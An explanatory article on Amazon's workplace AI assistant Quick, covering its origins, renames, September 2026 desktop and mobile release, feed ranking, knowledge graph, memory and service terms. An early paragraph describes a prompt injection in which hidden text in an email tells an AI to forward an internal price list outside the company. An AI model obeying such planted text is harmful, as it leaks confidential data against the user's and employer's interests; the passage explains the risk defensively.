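# Amazon Quick on mobile and desktop: the September 2026 release of Amazon's AI assistant for work

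## What is Amazon Quick, and where did it come from?

Amazon Quick is an AI assistant for office work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells it to companies and, since April 2026, to individuals. An employee types a question or request in ordinary language, and Quick answers from the company's own mail, chat, calendar, files, databases and business software. It can also act in many of those systems, such as by sending a message or booking a meeting. People use it in a web browser, in an app for Windows and macOS, on iPhone and Android, and through add-ins for programs such as Slack and Outlook. Amazon launched the product in October 2025 as Amazon Quick Suite, soon shortened the name to Amazon Quick, and has called it AWS Quick since November 2026.

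### What it adds to a chatbot

Suppose Ruth, a salesperson who looks after a few large customers, is about to meet one whose contract is up for renewal. A plain chatbot can use only what she gives it, so she has to find the last email thread, export the figures from the sales system, paste in a colleague's notes and explain who everybody is. Amazon pitched Quick as a way to avoid this work. In its October 2025 launch article, Amazon argued that consumer AI products lack both a connection to company data and the tools to get work done, and that many employers forbid them anyway. This contrast helps Amazon sell Quick, and buyers may see less of a difference. In June 2026, an analyst who had used Quick since its launch wrote in Constellation Research's *AWS really wants you to try Amazon Quick, eyes enterprise adoption* (2026) that it was handy. The analyst had not decided whether to pay for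 it on top of services from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, or whether it might replace one of them.

Quick reaches company data through connectors, which are links that let it read from another service and sometimes act there. Ruth's employer would connect Outlook, Slack and Salesforce, the customer relationship management (CRM) software where it records its customers and deals. Connectors differ in what they permit. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change*, a migration guide for users of an older Amazon assistant, the Google Drive connector can both supply documents for answers and perform actions, while the web crawler, which collects pages from websites, can only supply documents. At launch, Amazon counted more than 50 built-in connectors. It said Quick could reach over 1,000 more apps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to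 outside tools and data.

Quick needs more than access to Ruth's mail to identify which of forty threads concern the renewal, so it builds a knowledge graph, a stored map of the people, projects, documents and events in her work and the links between them. AWS says that Quick keeps a separate graph for each user and fills it from connected services and files. When Ruth asks about the renewal, Quick can follow the links from the customer's name to the people involved, the recent meetings, the relevant documents and the right chat channels.

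Memory consists of facts and habits that Quick keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones, such as Ruth's preference for one-page briefings. Amazon's documentation distinguishes memory from the graph, but its marketing doesn't always. In an April article (Amazon, 2026), a sales representative asks Quick to draft a note about a newly won customer. Quick suggests adding the communications team, because the representative once mentioned in Slack that this customer would make a good reference. Amazon attributes the suggestion to "long-term memory", but according to its documentation, connected data such as Slack messages is what the graph is built from.

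Quick carries out tasks through agents, AI programs that use tools to complete a task in several steps, with or without a person watching. Ruth could set an agent to run every weekday at seven, look up her customer meetings, collect the CRM record and recent mail for each, and write a briefing. AWS lists meeting preparation first among the jobs for scheduled agents. The agent runtime is the environment in which Quick's model reads the request, calls the tools and produces the result. The time an agent spends working counts against Ruth's agent hours, the metered monthly allowance that comes with a subscription. Her briefing arrives in the Activity Feed, a single prioritized list of messages, meetings and updates from connected services, with suggested actions. After the meeting, she can ask Quick to record the outcome in the CRM, which AWS includes in its description of how Quick can be used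 across the sales cycle.

All this access makes prompt injection more dangerous. A prompt injection is text placed in an email, file or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the customer's last email might contain a line, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling any AI system to forward the internal price list to an outside address. A chatbot that can only reply would at worst give Ruth a bad answer, but an assistant that can send mail could send the price list if it treated that line as an instruction from her.

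### The parts beside the assistant

Quick is also a bundle of tools, and AWS was still describing it that way in November 2026. Quick Sight draws dashboards, which are pages of charts that track a company's figures, and answers questions about the data behind them. Quick Research drafts a plan for answering a broad question, lets the user correct it, and writes a report with citations from company data and the web. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Quick Suite*, Quick Flows automates simpler repetitive jobs that any employee can describe to it, while Quick Automate is meant for technical teams whose processes cross departments and need approvals, such as signing up a new customer. Quick Index, a searchable store of the company's documents, underlies these tools. Colleagues share material in Spaces, so Ruth's team might use one to keep the contract, the support history and a sales dashboard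 for her customer. A newer part, Apps, builds small web applications from a written description.

### Two predecessors

Amazon Quick combines dashboards with an assistant because of its history. It began as an analytics product, Amazon QuickSight, and later became the designated successor to an assistant called Amazon Q Business. QuickSight customers and Q Business customers had quite different experiences.

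QuickSight was AWS's business-intelligence service, which turned company data into charts and reports. It had AI features well before its name changed. Under the label Amazon Q in QuickSight, it could answer questions about a dataset and write summaries for executives, and in March 2025 AWS released a feature for working through what-if scenarios. Amazon quoted Dilip Kumar, vice president of Amazon Q Business, on that feature, so the two product lines were already closely connected.

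On 9 October 2025, QuickSight became Quick Suite. Customers didn't have to migrate anything, because their dashboards, datasets, permissions and APIs all carried over, according to AWS's *Reimagine business intelligence*. The old product is now the dashboard component, spelled Quick Sight, in two words. Every QuickSight customer saw the new interface and branding from that day, including those in places where the new AI features did not yet work. Any count of Quick's customers therefore includes companies that originally signed up for a dashboard tool. In May 2026, the permission an administrator needed to close a Quick account still began with "quicksight".

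Q Business, an assistant that answers questions from company documents, remains a separate product that AWS did not convert in this way. AWS closed it to new customers on 31 July 2026. Existing customers still get bug fixes and security updates, but AWS no longer considers requests for new features and recommends that they move to Quick. They can move gradually by linking their Q Business index, the searchable copy of their documents, to Quick and running both products side by side.

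Blocked topics and other content rules do not transfer, however, and employees have to rebuild their Q Apps (small tools they made inside Q Business) as Quick Flows. Depending on how a company handles sign-in, linking the index can also give every Quick user access to it, and an administrator then has to recreate the old limits by hand. AWS calls Quick "the next evolution" of Q Business, but Q Business customers have to plan their move to it, while QuickSight customers were switched overnight.

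### The launch, and the changes of name

AWS launched Quick Suite straight into general availability, its term for a release it supports for production use. It skipped preview, the earlier stage in which a product is open for trial. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Quick Suite* (2025) lists four regions, or clusters of data centers, where the full product first ran: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Sydney and Ireland. Amazon said that tens of thousands of its employees and dozens of customers had tried it before the launch.

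Companies bought this first version, and their AWS administrators switched it on. Employees used it through a web page or through integrations with programs they already had, such as Office 365 and Slack, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches Quick Suite to bring AI agents into the enterprise workplace* (2025) reported. There was no desktop app. Over the following months, AWS mostly expanded where the product was available. In November it let companies embed the chat window in their own applications, and in March 2026 it extended full service to Tokyo, Frankfurt and London.

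AWS later dropped "Suite" from the product's name. AWS's *Amazon Quick Suite Embedded Chat is now available* (2025), published in November, still uses the full name. By 8 January 2026, AWS News Feed (2026), a site that collects AWS announcements, had a headline using "Amazon Quick". The official notice of the London opening by AWS (2026) also used the shorter name.

Amazon changed the product's name a second time in the autumn, from "Amazon Quick" to "AWS Quick". Releasebot's *Amazon Quicksight Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Amazon's notices and still files them under the 2025 name, has "Amazon Quick" on 9 October 2026, both names from 22 October to 2 November, and only "AWS Quick" from 11 November. Amazon applied for a US trademark on the new name on 5 November, according to Nebula's *Amazon filed the trademark “AWS QUICK”*. By the end of November, Jigar Thakkar, the vice president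 responsible for the product, had used only the new name in an article on new features, *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026).

Quick Suite, Amazon Quick and AWS Quick are names for the same product. The name on a page is a poor guide to the page's age, because AWS edits its old pages. The 9 October 2025 entry in AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Quick User Guide* gives QuickSight's new name as "Amazon Quick", although AWS used a different name that day. AWS now lists the blog post that announced the change under the title "AWS Quick Sight evolves to AWS Quick", but the summary below it still uses the name Amazon Quick Suite.

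### From the browser to the desktop

The larger change came on 28 April 2026, when AWS released a preview of a desktop app for macOS and Windows. In the browser, Quick could use only what someone had uploaded or connected. The app could read and work with files directly on the computer, send notifications, and operate the web browser and other desktop programs, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now available as a desktop application for macOS and Windows* (2026). It ran from a single region, Northern Virginia. The personal knowledge graph launched with the app. Its practical benefit, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land, is that someone who has taught Quick how to draft a certain kind of email does not have to teach it again the next day.

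In its own account, Amazon put more emphasis on the app's ability to keep running between requests. Before a two o'clock meeting like Ruth's, it could bring up, unprompted, the relevant Slack threads and the document she had edited the day before. The user guide published that day already covered an activity feed and agents that run on a schedule.

AWS also introduced two new plans, Free and Plus, which let anyone sign up with a personal email address or an existing Google, Apple, GitHub or Amazon login. They didn't need an AWS account, according to AWS's *Start using Amazon Quick for free in minutes* (2026). Ruth could now start on her own, whereas six months earlier she would have had to wait for her employer's administrator. AWS advertises the free plan as needing no "IT involvement". On the same day, AWS added connectors for Google Workspace, Zoom, Airtable, Dropbox and Microsoft Teams,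 which made Quick more useful to people outside large companies.

On 17 June 2026 AWS followed with what it called autonomous agents, which can work continuously instead of only running at set times as scheduled agents do. The user decides how much freedom an agent has, from approving each step to setting a broad goal and letting the agent work alone. AWS's *Amazon Quick announces autonomous agents, multi-dataset analytics, and redesigned activity feed* (2026) lists following up on stalled deals as one use. Ruth might have an agent watch her renewals and draft a reminder whenever a customer stops replying, checking every draft herself at first and perhaps later letting routine ones go out without her review.

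She could deal with the results in the redesigned feed. Without opening another program, she could answer email and Slack messages, approve requests, and mark items with a thumbs up or down to change what the feed showed first. The update also let users ask one question across several databases at once. Constellation Research reported that a mobile app launched at the same event.

Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of agentic AI, explained the reasoning behind all this in a keynote there. He argued that using Quick more gives it more context, which improves the results, so people trust it more and give it more work. He called this a virtuous cycle. It may well be one, but it would also make Quick steadily harder to leave, since Ruth's accumulated context is most useful inside the product that collected it. The cycle also depends on the assistant being within reach all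 day. In the summer of 2026 it was only partly so, because the desktop app was still a preview and the Activity Feed had not come to the phone. Amazon closed both gaps on 9 September.

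## What did Amazon release on 9 September 2026?

Amazon made the desktop app for Windows and macOS, which had been in preview since April, generally available. It added the Activity Feed, previously a desktop feature, to the iPhone and Android apps. It also linked the desktop and phone apps, so that work started on one carries over to the other. Amazon announced about a dozen smaller changes as well, some of which customers had already had for weeks.

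### The desktop app and the phone apps

According to AWS's *Amazon Quick desktop app is now generally available on macOS and Windows* (2026), the desktop app now runs from seven regions instead of one: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Sydney, Tokyo, Ireland, London and Frankfurt. AWS already offered the full browser version of Quick in all seven. Most of the desktop app's features date from the preview.

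The phone apps weren't new either. The App Store's *Amazon Quick Suite* listing shows that an iPhone app was available by January 2026. The mobile app that Constellation Research reported as launching in June may have been a rebuilt version. The September release added the activity feed to the phone apps, with the same list as on the desktop, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick activity feed now available on iOS and Android mobile devices* (2026). Ruth could now use the feed to answer her customer's email and read her scheduled morning briefing while waiting for a train.

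The two apps now share chats, folders and agents. Ruth can give an agent a task on her laptop, check its progress on her phone, and continue the same conversation back at her desk. Syncing had been a weakness. In April, AWS promised that memory, the knowledge graph and agents would carry over between the browser and the desktop app. Two months later, Constellation Research's *Why Amazon Quick could be more strategic than recognized* (2026) found that these two versions did not quite sync, and reported that AWS planned to align them within weeks. AWS's September promise covers the desktop and phone apps but not the browser.

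### Agents, feed and answers

AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026) covers most of the smaller changes. Scheduled agents and agents that watch for an event now run in Amazon's cloud and deliver their results to the feed even when the user's laptop is closed.

The feed gained filters, a better view for catching up after time away, and a daily briefing that refreshes three times a day. Users can search up to seven days of feed items. To find an older message, they have to look in Outlook or Slack, or ask Quick in a chat.

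Answers now include inline citations that point from a statement to its source document or message. AWS says these let users verify every answer. They make checking quicker, but Ruth still has to open the source to see whether it supports what Quick wrote.

Spaces and Apps now run inside the desktop app, and users can turn a folder that Quick has indexed on their computer into a searchable Space. Colleagues can share files and publish agents and skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task) for others to install. AWS also listed a catalog of official skills, though it had added that catalog to its user guide in June. Subscribers got more agent hours.

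### The three controls for administrators

The same notice lists mobile device management, custom per-user permissions and data loss prevention through Microsoft Purview as new features for administrators, although at least two of the three existed in August.

Employers use mobile device management software to set up, update and secure the devices they give to staff. It also covers laptops, as in an AWS article on managing Macs. Ruth's IT department could use it to install Quick on every sales laptop from one place. According to the November copy of AWS's *Setting up Amazon Quick on desktop for enterprise deployments*, the department could also turn off the app's automatic updates and send out new versions on its own schedule. Quick already had a few settings of its own for phones. By May, an administrator could require a PIN or fingerprint, insist on the latest operating system, and choose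 how long people stayed signed in, according to AWS's *Managing mobile settings*.

Per-user permissions let an administrator decide which Quick features each person may use. For example, an employee could have access to the desktop app while a temporary contractor does not. According to AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026), dated 19 August, administrators could already assign a set of permissions to individual users, roles or the whole account. That update added a setting that keeps new AI features off until an administrator allows them. In September, AWS did not explain what had changed in per-user permissions since then.

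Companies use Microsoft Purview to label documents by how sensitive they are, and data loss prevention rules keep those documents from going where they shouldn't. AWS announced the link between Purview and Quick on 14 August. For each label, an administrator sets Quick to block the file, warn the user or allow it. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports data loss prevention with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives the example of a financial company that keeps "Highly Confidential" files out of shared Spaces and lets "Internal" ones in with a warning. If Ruth's employer had labeled its price list "Highly Confidential" and chosen to block that label, she would get an error message when she tried to upload it. According to AWS's *Data loss prevention*, Quick applies these checks to files entering chats, Spaces and knowledge bases (the document collections it searches). Prices that Ruth typed into a chat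 would presumably pass, since there is no file to check.

### What general availability commits Amazon to

The move out of preview mattered to companies mostly because of the contract. Under the service terms that AWS published in May 2026, a preview comes "as is" and AWS can withdraw it at any time. Customers get no service-level agreement (SLA), which is a promise that a service will run reliably, with compensation when it doesn't. AWS also tells customers to treat a preview as something to evaluate and, unless it says otherwise, to keep sensitive data out of it. That condition is awkward for an app designed to read an employee's mail and files. A cautious employer could hardly have given the preview to its sales team, so the end of that condition was probably the most useful part of the release for such a company.

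AWS commits to offering a service level agreement (SLA) for every paid service that is generally available, and Quick's was in place before September. The 4 June 2026 version of the *Amazon Quick Service Level Agreement* sets a monthly uptime target of 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes of complete outage in 30 days. If Quick misses the target, a customer can claim 10% of the month's charges in the affected region as a credit against future bills. The credit rises to 25% if uptime falls below 99%, and to 100% if it falls below 95%, or about 36 hours of outage. The customer has to file the claim and supply the evidence, and users on the free plan have no charges to recover.

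However, AWS calculates uptime only from page loads on the Quick website and one technical call that companies use to embed a dashboard in their own software. Agents and the feed do not enter the calculation directly. Any five-minute interval in which a customer makes no such request counts as fully available. If Ruth's overnight agent failed at three in the morning, while nobody at her company had Quick open, the uptime for those minutes would be 100%. AWS may grant credits for other kinds of failure at its discretion. Its September statement that Quick "maintains AWS SLA commitments" therefore gives a buyer little assurance about the background agents announced on the same day.

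General availability also makes it harder for AWS to drop the product suddenly. The AWS Customer Agreement, as reproduced by ConductAtlas (a site that compares versions of companies' terms), requires AWS to give at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function of a generally available service that a customer is using. It also requires 90 days' notice before AWS makes an SLA worse.

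On its November pricing page, AWS lists round-the-clock support for the plans it sells to organizations, but not for those it sells to individuals and small teams.

### Who could use which app

In September AWS invited existing Quick users to download the desktop app and did not restrict it to particular plans. AWS has since published conflicting information about whether the Free plan includes the app. Its pricing page of 23 November listed the app in all six plans, including Free. A week later, its product FAQ still limited the app to Plus, Professional and Enterprise, with a 30-day trial of Plus for every new user. Someone who stays on Free after the trial may have to try the app to find out whether it still works.

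People who already had access to Quick got the phone app at no extra charge. The November pricing page lists the app only for organizations, but AWS's September notice about the phone feed invited newcomers to create a free account, so individuals could presumably use the app too.

For companies, access to the desktop app depends on the region that hosts their Quick account. A salesperson in Madrid could use the app in September if her employer's account was in Ireland. An administrator also has to turn on desktop access once for the whole company, and can first exclude people who should wait. People with Free or Plus accounts skip this step. AWS gave no separate list of regions for the phone app.

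AWS offers the desktop app only in regions that support Quick's agent features. By 20 November, AWS listed twelve such regions: the original seven plus Mumbai, Singapore, Paris, São Paulo and the western region of GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work.

### Amazon's demonstration

AWS's *Amazon Quick is now generally available on desktop* shows how the parts work together using the example of an account executive at a manufacturing company who has an important upcoming customer meeting. Her job is much like Ruth's.

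She starts on her laptop by typing one request for a meeting brief, which Quick assembles in the background. In the morning, in the feed on her phone, she approves an addition to the brief and responds to a request about a pipeline review (a check on the deals in progress) for her vice president. She does both without opening another app. Back on the laptop, she finds the finished brief in the desktop app's Mission Control panel, reads it and shares it with her account team. After the meeting, she uses her phone to have Quick refine and send a follow-up message to the customer, then prepare the next morning's materials for the engineering team.

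Much of the laptop work was already possible during the preview. With the September additions, the executive can deal with the brief in the feed on her phone, then resume on the laptop because the two apps sync.

The example is staged, and everything in it goes right. Quick finds the correct documents, and the message to the customer needs no correction after it is sent. AWS does not say how long the brief took or how much editing it needed. The person controls the steps that matter most, since she approves the change to the brief, reads the result before sharing it and asks for the follow-up herself. AWS says in the same article that items agents resolve on their own disappear from the feed. The demonstration does not show this, though a mistake there would be the hardest for her to notice.

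### How the press described it

News reports led with different parts of the release. *Amazon makes its agentic AI platform Quick generally available for desktop* (Dotson, 2026) led with the desktop app and presented Quick as a remedy for the hundreds of notifications that can pile up before lunch. Dotson called the phone feed "updated", although it was new to the phone. GeekWire led with the feed's arrival on phones, called the feed Quick's signature feature, and described Quick as Amazon's entry in a crowded market that includes Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini.

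Quick was already available on Windows and macOS before September, though some coverage could suggest otherwise. TMTPost's *亚马逊云科技Amazon Quick桌面应用上线macOS/Windows*, a Chinese news brief of 11 September, announces in its headline that the desktop app has gone live on the two systems, and mentions only in the text that customers had tried it in preview. Amazon's own article is also easy to misread, because Amazon added the September news to the top of its April launch article. The page announces general availability "today" and, further down, the launch of a new desktop app. A note at the top gives both dates.

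Anyone with a Quick subscription could install the preview on either system from 28 April. GeekWire reported the sequence correctly. It also reported, from a June interview with Swami Sivasubramanian, that a team of about six engineers began work on the app in late January and shipped it three months later.

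## How does the Activity Feed decide what needs attention?

An AI model reads each new message, summarizes it and labels it by importance. AWS's guides and launch articles describe the labels, some of the habits Quick learns from and how users can correct it. They don't give the ranking method or an error rate.

### One email's path to the feed

Suppose Dana, who handles purchasing at Ruth's customer, emails Ruth at 10:02 on a Tuesday to ask whether the renewal price includes support. She needs an answer by Thursday. A built-in program called the feed agent finds the email in Ruth's Outlook inbox. According to AWS's *Skills and agents*, in June 2026 the feed agent checked mail, chat and calendars every 15 minutes unless the user chose another interval, so Dana's email might reach the feed at about 10:15. The delay hardly matters for a Thursday deadline, but it would matter to a colleague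 who needs a figure during a call.

The agent can find only what Ruth has connected. In May, AWS's *Settings* page listed Outlook and Gmail for mail, Outlook and Google for calendars, and Slack and Teams for chat. For Slack, the list covered direct messages and mentions, so a remark about Dana's company in a busy channel would not reach the feed unless someone tagged Ruth. But AWS's June guide gives "general channel activity" as an example of what the feed shows at low priority, which doesn't quite match the May list. Ruth's CRM was also not on that list, though AWS included CRM among the feed's sources in September.

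Next, the agent writes a short summary of the email and gives it one of three importance levels. The June version of AWS's *Understanding the desktop interface* defines them as follows:

| Level | Meaning | AWS's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Important | Needs immediate attention | Direct mentions, urgent requests, time-sensitive updates |
| Informational | Relevant, but needs no immediate action | Project updates, team announcements |
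| Low priority | Can wait | General channel activity, messages sent for information |

Dana's question should be marked Important because it asks for something by a date. Suppose she had instead written that her company was "looking at a few options for next year". That message has no request or deadline, but a good salesperson would answer it before anything else. AWS's examples of important items are mostly about urgency, so it seems a quietly worded warning like this could be marked Informational.

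The finished item shows its source service, the summary, a colored tag for the level, and buttons for actions Quick can carry out. If a reply seems appropriate, Quick also drafts one. Ruth can reply to, forward, or delegate the item there. She should check the draft against the contract before sending it, because a polite, fluent answer about support could still be wrong.

According to the June documentation, users can edit the feed agent's prompt, the written instructions it follows each time it runs. They can also choose which AI model it uses, from settings called Fast, Balanced and Smart. This suggests that a language model does at least part of the sorting by following instructions in ordinary English. Ruth could, for example, add a line telling the agent to treat anything from her five largest customers as Important. Two colleagues who receive the same message may therefore see different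 labels. AWS does not say how much accuracy Ruth would lose by choosing Fast.

### Learning from habits and corrections

Quick also adjusts the feed to each user. In June, AWS's *Get back hours every day with autonomous agents in Amazon Quick* (2026) said the feed learns which messages the user always answers fast, which threads they skip, and which topics take up their week. The September launch article added the user's relationships to this list.

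These clues are reasonable, but they can mislead. People often answer easy messages at once and put off hard ones, so a fast reply can mean the message was trivial. Ruth may skip a thread for a month because a colleague is handling it, then need it when the colleague goes on leave. AWS does not explain how Quick weighs such clues against a message's content.

Learning from habits could also reinforce the feed's mistakes. If the feed ranks one customer's messages low, Ruth will probably open fewer of them and answer more slowly. If Quick then interprets her slowness as a lack of interest, it will keep ranking them low. Whether this happens depends on details that AWS has not described, such as whether the feed distinguishes messages Ruth never saw from those she chose to ignore.

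Ruth can correct the feed with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which came with the June redesign. AWS does not specify what a vote applies to. A thumbs-down on a newsletter from Dana's company might lower that newsletter, everything from that sender, or everything about that customer. Ruth would have to watch the feed for a few days to find out. Editing the agent's prompt is slower but less ambiguous.

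Votes also work much better for correcting messages ranked too high than messages ranked too low. Ruth can vote down a lunch menu that she sees at the top of the feed. But if the feed buries Dana's warning, Ruth can't give it a thumbs-up until she finds it some other way, for example by scrolling through the lower levels or when Dana calls to ask why nobody replied. Unless Ruth looks for buried messages, her votes will mostly train the feed to show less.

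The feed also combines messages. In AWS's June example, it turns six messages about an escalation (a problem referred to someone more senior) into one summary card with draft replies. This would save Ruth from reading the same complaint six times, but she could miss a separate question in one of the messages if the summary leaves it out.

### Catch-up mode and routines

Catch-up mode is for people returning from a day of meetings or a holiday. AWS said in June that it shows one summary of everything that happened while the user was away, organized by importance level. The rest of the feed uses the same levels, so a message that the agent ranked too low on arrival will probably appear near the bottom of the summary too. AWS does not say how far back the summary goes. The feed's search goes back only seven days, so after a two-week holiday Ruth would be wise to check her inbox too.

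Routines put items in the feed because the user asked for them, as Ruth did with her morning briefing. According to AWS, a routine can draw on any connected data source. Other examples of scheduled agents in the June documentation include one that scans new email every 30 minutes for anything urgent and another that summarizes a project's Slack channel at 5 p.m.

A routine can also guard against the feed's mistakes. Ruth could ask for a list, every day at four, of all the emails from her ten largest customers that she hasn't answered. The routine would only have to check who wrote and whether she replied, not judge which emails are important. An AI model still carries out the routine and could make errors, but they would probably be different from the feed agent's.

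### What had changed by November

AWS reorganized the feed over the autumn. The November version of AWS's *Understanding the desktop interface* says the Feed area now holds the user's calendar and to-do list as well as the prioritized items. The home screen opens with Quick Briefs, a summary of the highest-priority items with a link to the full feed. The page no longer describes the three levels and points to a separate page about the feed. The November version of *Settings* also drops the list of feed sources and the control for how often the agent checks. It is therefore safest to treat the levels and the 15-minute interval as describing the product in June, when the desktop app was still in preview.

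On 30 November AWS announced a preview in which Quick also judges how urgent each change is. According to the notice, as copied by Releasebot, Quick looks for changes across email, meetings, chat, documents, dashboards and news, including meetings the user missed and threads the user was never on. If new pricing appears, for example, Quick can revise a proposal the user had promised to colleagues. It can send a phone notification if the matter can't wait, while less urgent changes stay in Quick or in the feed. Quick shows its sources and sends nothing without approval. A company's administrator has to request access to the preview.

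For Ruth, this would widen the search well beyond her inbox. It would also make a wrong judgment harder to notice, because her phone would stay silent both when nothing urgent had happened and when Quick had missed something urgent.

### The knowledge graph

Dana's vague remark about "options" matters because her contract is about to expire, which the email doesn't mention. Quick's knowledge graph is meant to supply this sort of background. The graph maps people and things, which AWS calls entities, and the links between them, which it calls edges.

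In June, AWS's *Knowledge graph* listed ten categories of entity. The examples from Ruth's work here are invented:

| Category | What it covers | An example from Ruth's work |
|---|---|---|
| Person | People the user deals with | Dana |
| Customer | Client and partner organizations | Dana's company |
| Channel | Slack and Teams channels | The account team's channel |
| Event | Meetings, incidents, milestones | Tuesday's renewal meeting |
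| Creative Work | Documents, presentations, reports | The pricing proposal |
| Project | Projects and initiatives | The contract renewal |
| Action | Tasks and follow-ups | "Send revised price by Thursday" |
| Product | Products, services, tools | The support package |
| Defined Term | Jargon and abbreviations | The company's name for a discount tier |
| Place | Offices and other locations | The customer's main plant |

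Quick fills these categories with entities from Slack messages, channels, threads and direct messages. It also uses the senders and recipients of emails and whatever the text refers to. It can read files on the computer too, if the user turns that on for each folder. Indexing a folder for search is a separate setting, so Ruth could make her contracts searchable without adding their contents to the graph.

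Most of the graph's usefulness comes from its edges. Dana's email names no project, but Dana has an edge to her company, the company has one to the renewal, and the renewal has edges to Tuesday's meeting, the pricing proposal and the promise to send a revised price. When Ruth asks Quick to prepare her for a call with Dana, it can follow these edges to material that never mentions Dana, such as the proposal, which a keyword search for "Dana" would miss.

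AWS describes the graph mainly as a help in conversations. In September it said that the feed learns the user's relationships, which suggests that the feed benefits from the graph too, but AWS does not explain in its documentation whether the feed agent uses the graph when it chooses a level. PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them, appears in the June guide as the default setting for the size of the dots when a user displays the graph as a picture. Nothing in that guide connects PageRank to the order of the feed, and the November guide no longer names it. It would be a poor way to rank a feed, because the company-wide announcements channel probably has more connections than Dana does.

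The graph can contain mistakes. Quick might merge two people named Dana, or list a customer as a product. By November, according to AWS's *Your knowledge graph and My context*, a user could open any entity to see the files and messages it came from, then rename it, move it to another category or delete it. The source list is the most helpful of these, since it shows Ruth where Quick got its information. She can also reset the whole graph, which is permanent, though Quick can rebuild it from the same sources if she leaves automatic extraction on.

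Between June and November, AWS also replaced the ten categories with a longer and more flexible set, which includes decisions and, where relevant, datasets and dashboards. AWS now describes the set as "supplied at runtime", which presumably means it can change the categories without updating the app. Users also seem to have lost some control over extraction. In June they could turn it on or off separately for Slack, email and other services. The November page describes a single switch for all connected apps, although its advice on resetting still suggests narrowing the extraction to remove one source. The China version of the November guide, AWS's *Knowledge graph*, still explains how to add folders, while the main version lists only connected apps as data sources.

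### Memory

Memory, by contrast, comes from the user's conversations with Quick. AWS added it to chat in December 2025 so that people would not have to repeat their preferred format, acronyms and dashboards, according to its *Amazon Quick Suite now supports memory for chat agents* (2025). By July 2026 it also covered a user's role, responsibilities and common tasks. AWS's *Ask questions, explore data, and get insights with chat in Amazon Quick* advises people to state preferences explicitly, such as liking reports in table form. It also says that Quick does not share a user's memories with other users, and that chat memory does not work for companies that manage their own encryption keys through AWS.

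In Ruth's case, the graph would record that Dana works for the customer and attended Tuesday's meeting. Memory would record that Ruth prefers one-page briefings, or the steps she likes Quick to follow when it prepares a quote. In May, the desktop app labeled these two kinds of memory "facts" and "procedures". It showed each memory on a card with a certainty percentage and a count of how often the user had confirmed or rejected it. AWS did not explain how it calculated the percentage, so a memory marked 90% isn't necessarily right nine times out of ten, but a low figure is a good reason to check the memory.

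Users can edit or delete individual memories, or stop Quick from learning from their conversations. Because memory and the graph are separate, clearing one doesn't clear the other. If Ruth resets her graph after changing jobs, Quick will still remember what she said in chat about her old customers until she deletes those memories too.

### What an error rate would mean in practice

AWS advertises the phone feed with the words "Never miss something time-sensitive". No sorting system can catch every time-sensitive item, and AWS gives no error rate, so outsiders can only work out what a plausible rate would mean. All the numbers below are invented.

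Ruth receives 200 items a day, and 10 of them need her to act. The feed flags 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 190. On an average day, it flags 9.5 items that need action and 9.5 that don't. Half of its flags are wrong, even though both rates sound excellent, because the items that don't need action outnumber those that do by 19 to 1.

Ruth still has only 19 items to read instead of 200. But every two days, on average, the feed fails to flag one message that needs an answer. That adds up to 120 missed messages over a year of 240 working days.

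A single accuracy figure would hide this. The feed in the example labels 190 of 200 items correctly, so AWS could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A feed that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate, since it would be right about the 190 unimportant items and wrong only about the 10 important ones. Buyers would learn more by asking AWS for both the share of important items the feed catches and the share of flagged items that turn out to matter.

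Making the feed stricter or more generous trades one kind of error for the other:

| Invented setting | Real items shown per day | False items shown per day | Real items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1.9 | One a day |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 | One every two days |
| Generous: catches 99%, wrongly flags 15% | 9.9 | 28.5 | One every ten days |

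The strict feed is probably the worst for Ruth, though it would look best in a demonstration because nearly everything on the screen matters. If she needs 20 seconds to dismiss a false item, moving from the middle setting to the generous one would add about six minutes to her day, but she would miss two fewer messages a week, and one of those could be Dana's. Someone whose messages are mostly routine might reasonably prefer the strict version. AWS doesn't document a control for this balance, though in June a user could have tried to change it by rewriting the feed agent's prompt.

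### When people stop checking the inbox

The harm from missed items depends on whether Ruth still checks her inbox. Suppose the feed misses one important message every two days. If she skims her inbox once a day and catches four out of five of those messages, she misses only one in ten days. If she stops skimming, she misses all five. A message from Dana that she would have found that evening now goes unseen until Dana writes again or signs with someone else.

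She would have good reasons to stop. Skimming 200 items takes up the time she got the feed to save, and on most days she would find nothing. AWS also encourages stopping by promising a single view, so that people don't have to check each tool separately.

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that people do relax in this way. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that pointed out events. The aid was very reliable but missed a few events. Students without the aid caught 97% of those events, while students who had it caught only 59%. The gauges were accurate and in plain view the whole time, much as Ruth's inbox would be.

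The students also sometimes made the opposite mistake of following the aid's advice when the gauges showed it was wrong. For Ruth, the equivalent would be sending a draft reply that contradicts the contract in her files. The students were in a simulator and had no commissions at stake, so the size of the effect may well be different for a salesperson handling email. But the experiment shows that an aid can make people miss things they would have caught on their own.

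An employer can measure how often the feed misses items that need action before it tells staff to rely on it. In the invented example, the feed leaves 181 items a day unflagged, and about one in 360 of them needed action. Ruth could check a day's unflagged items and easily find no mistakes. Five salespeople checking theirs for a week would review about 4,500 items and could expect to find 12 or 13 that needed action. They would learn what kinds of message the feed tends to miss, and could add those to its instructions or set up a routine to catch them.

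## How do Quick's agents keep working after the laptop is closed?

Quick's agents keep working because they run in Amazon's cloud. In the spring preview, they ran on the user's own computer and stopped when that computer stopped. Amazon announced the move to the cloud in September as a convenience. By November, Amazon's cloud also held the user's conversations, memory and knowledge graph.

### The local design of spring 2026

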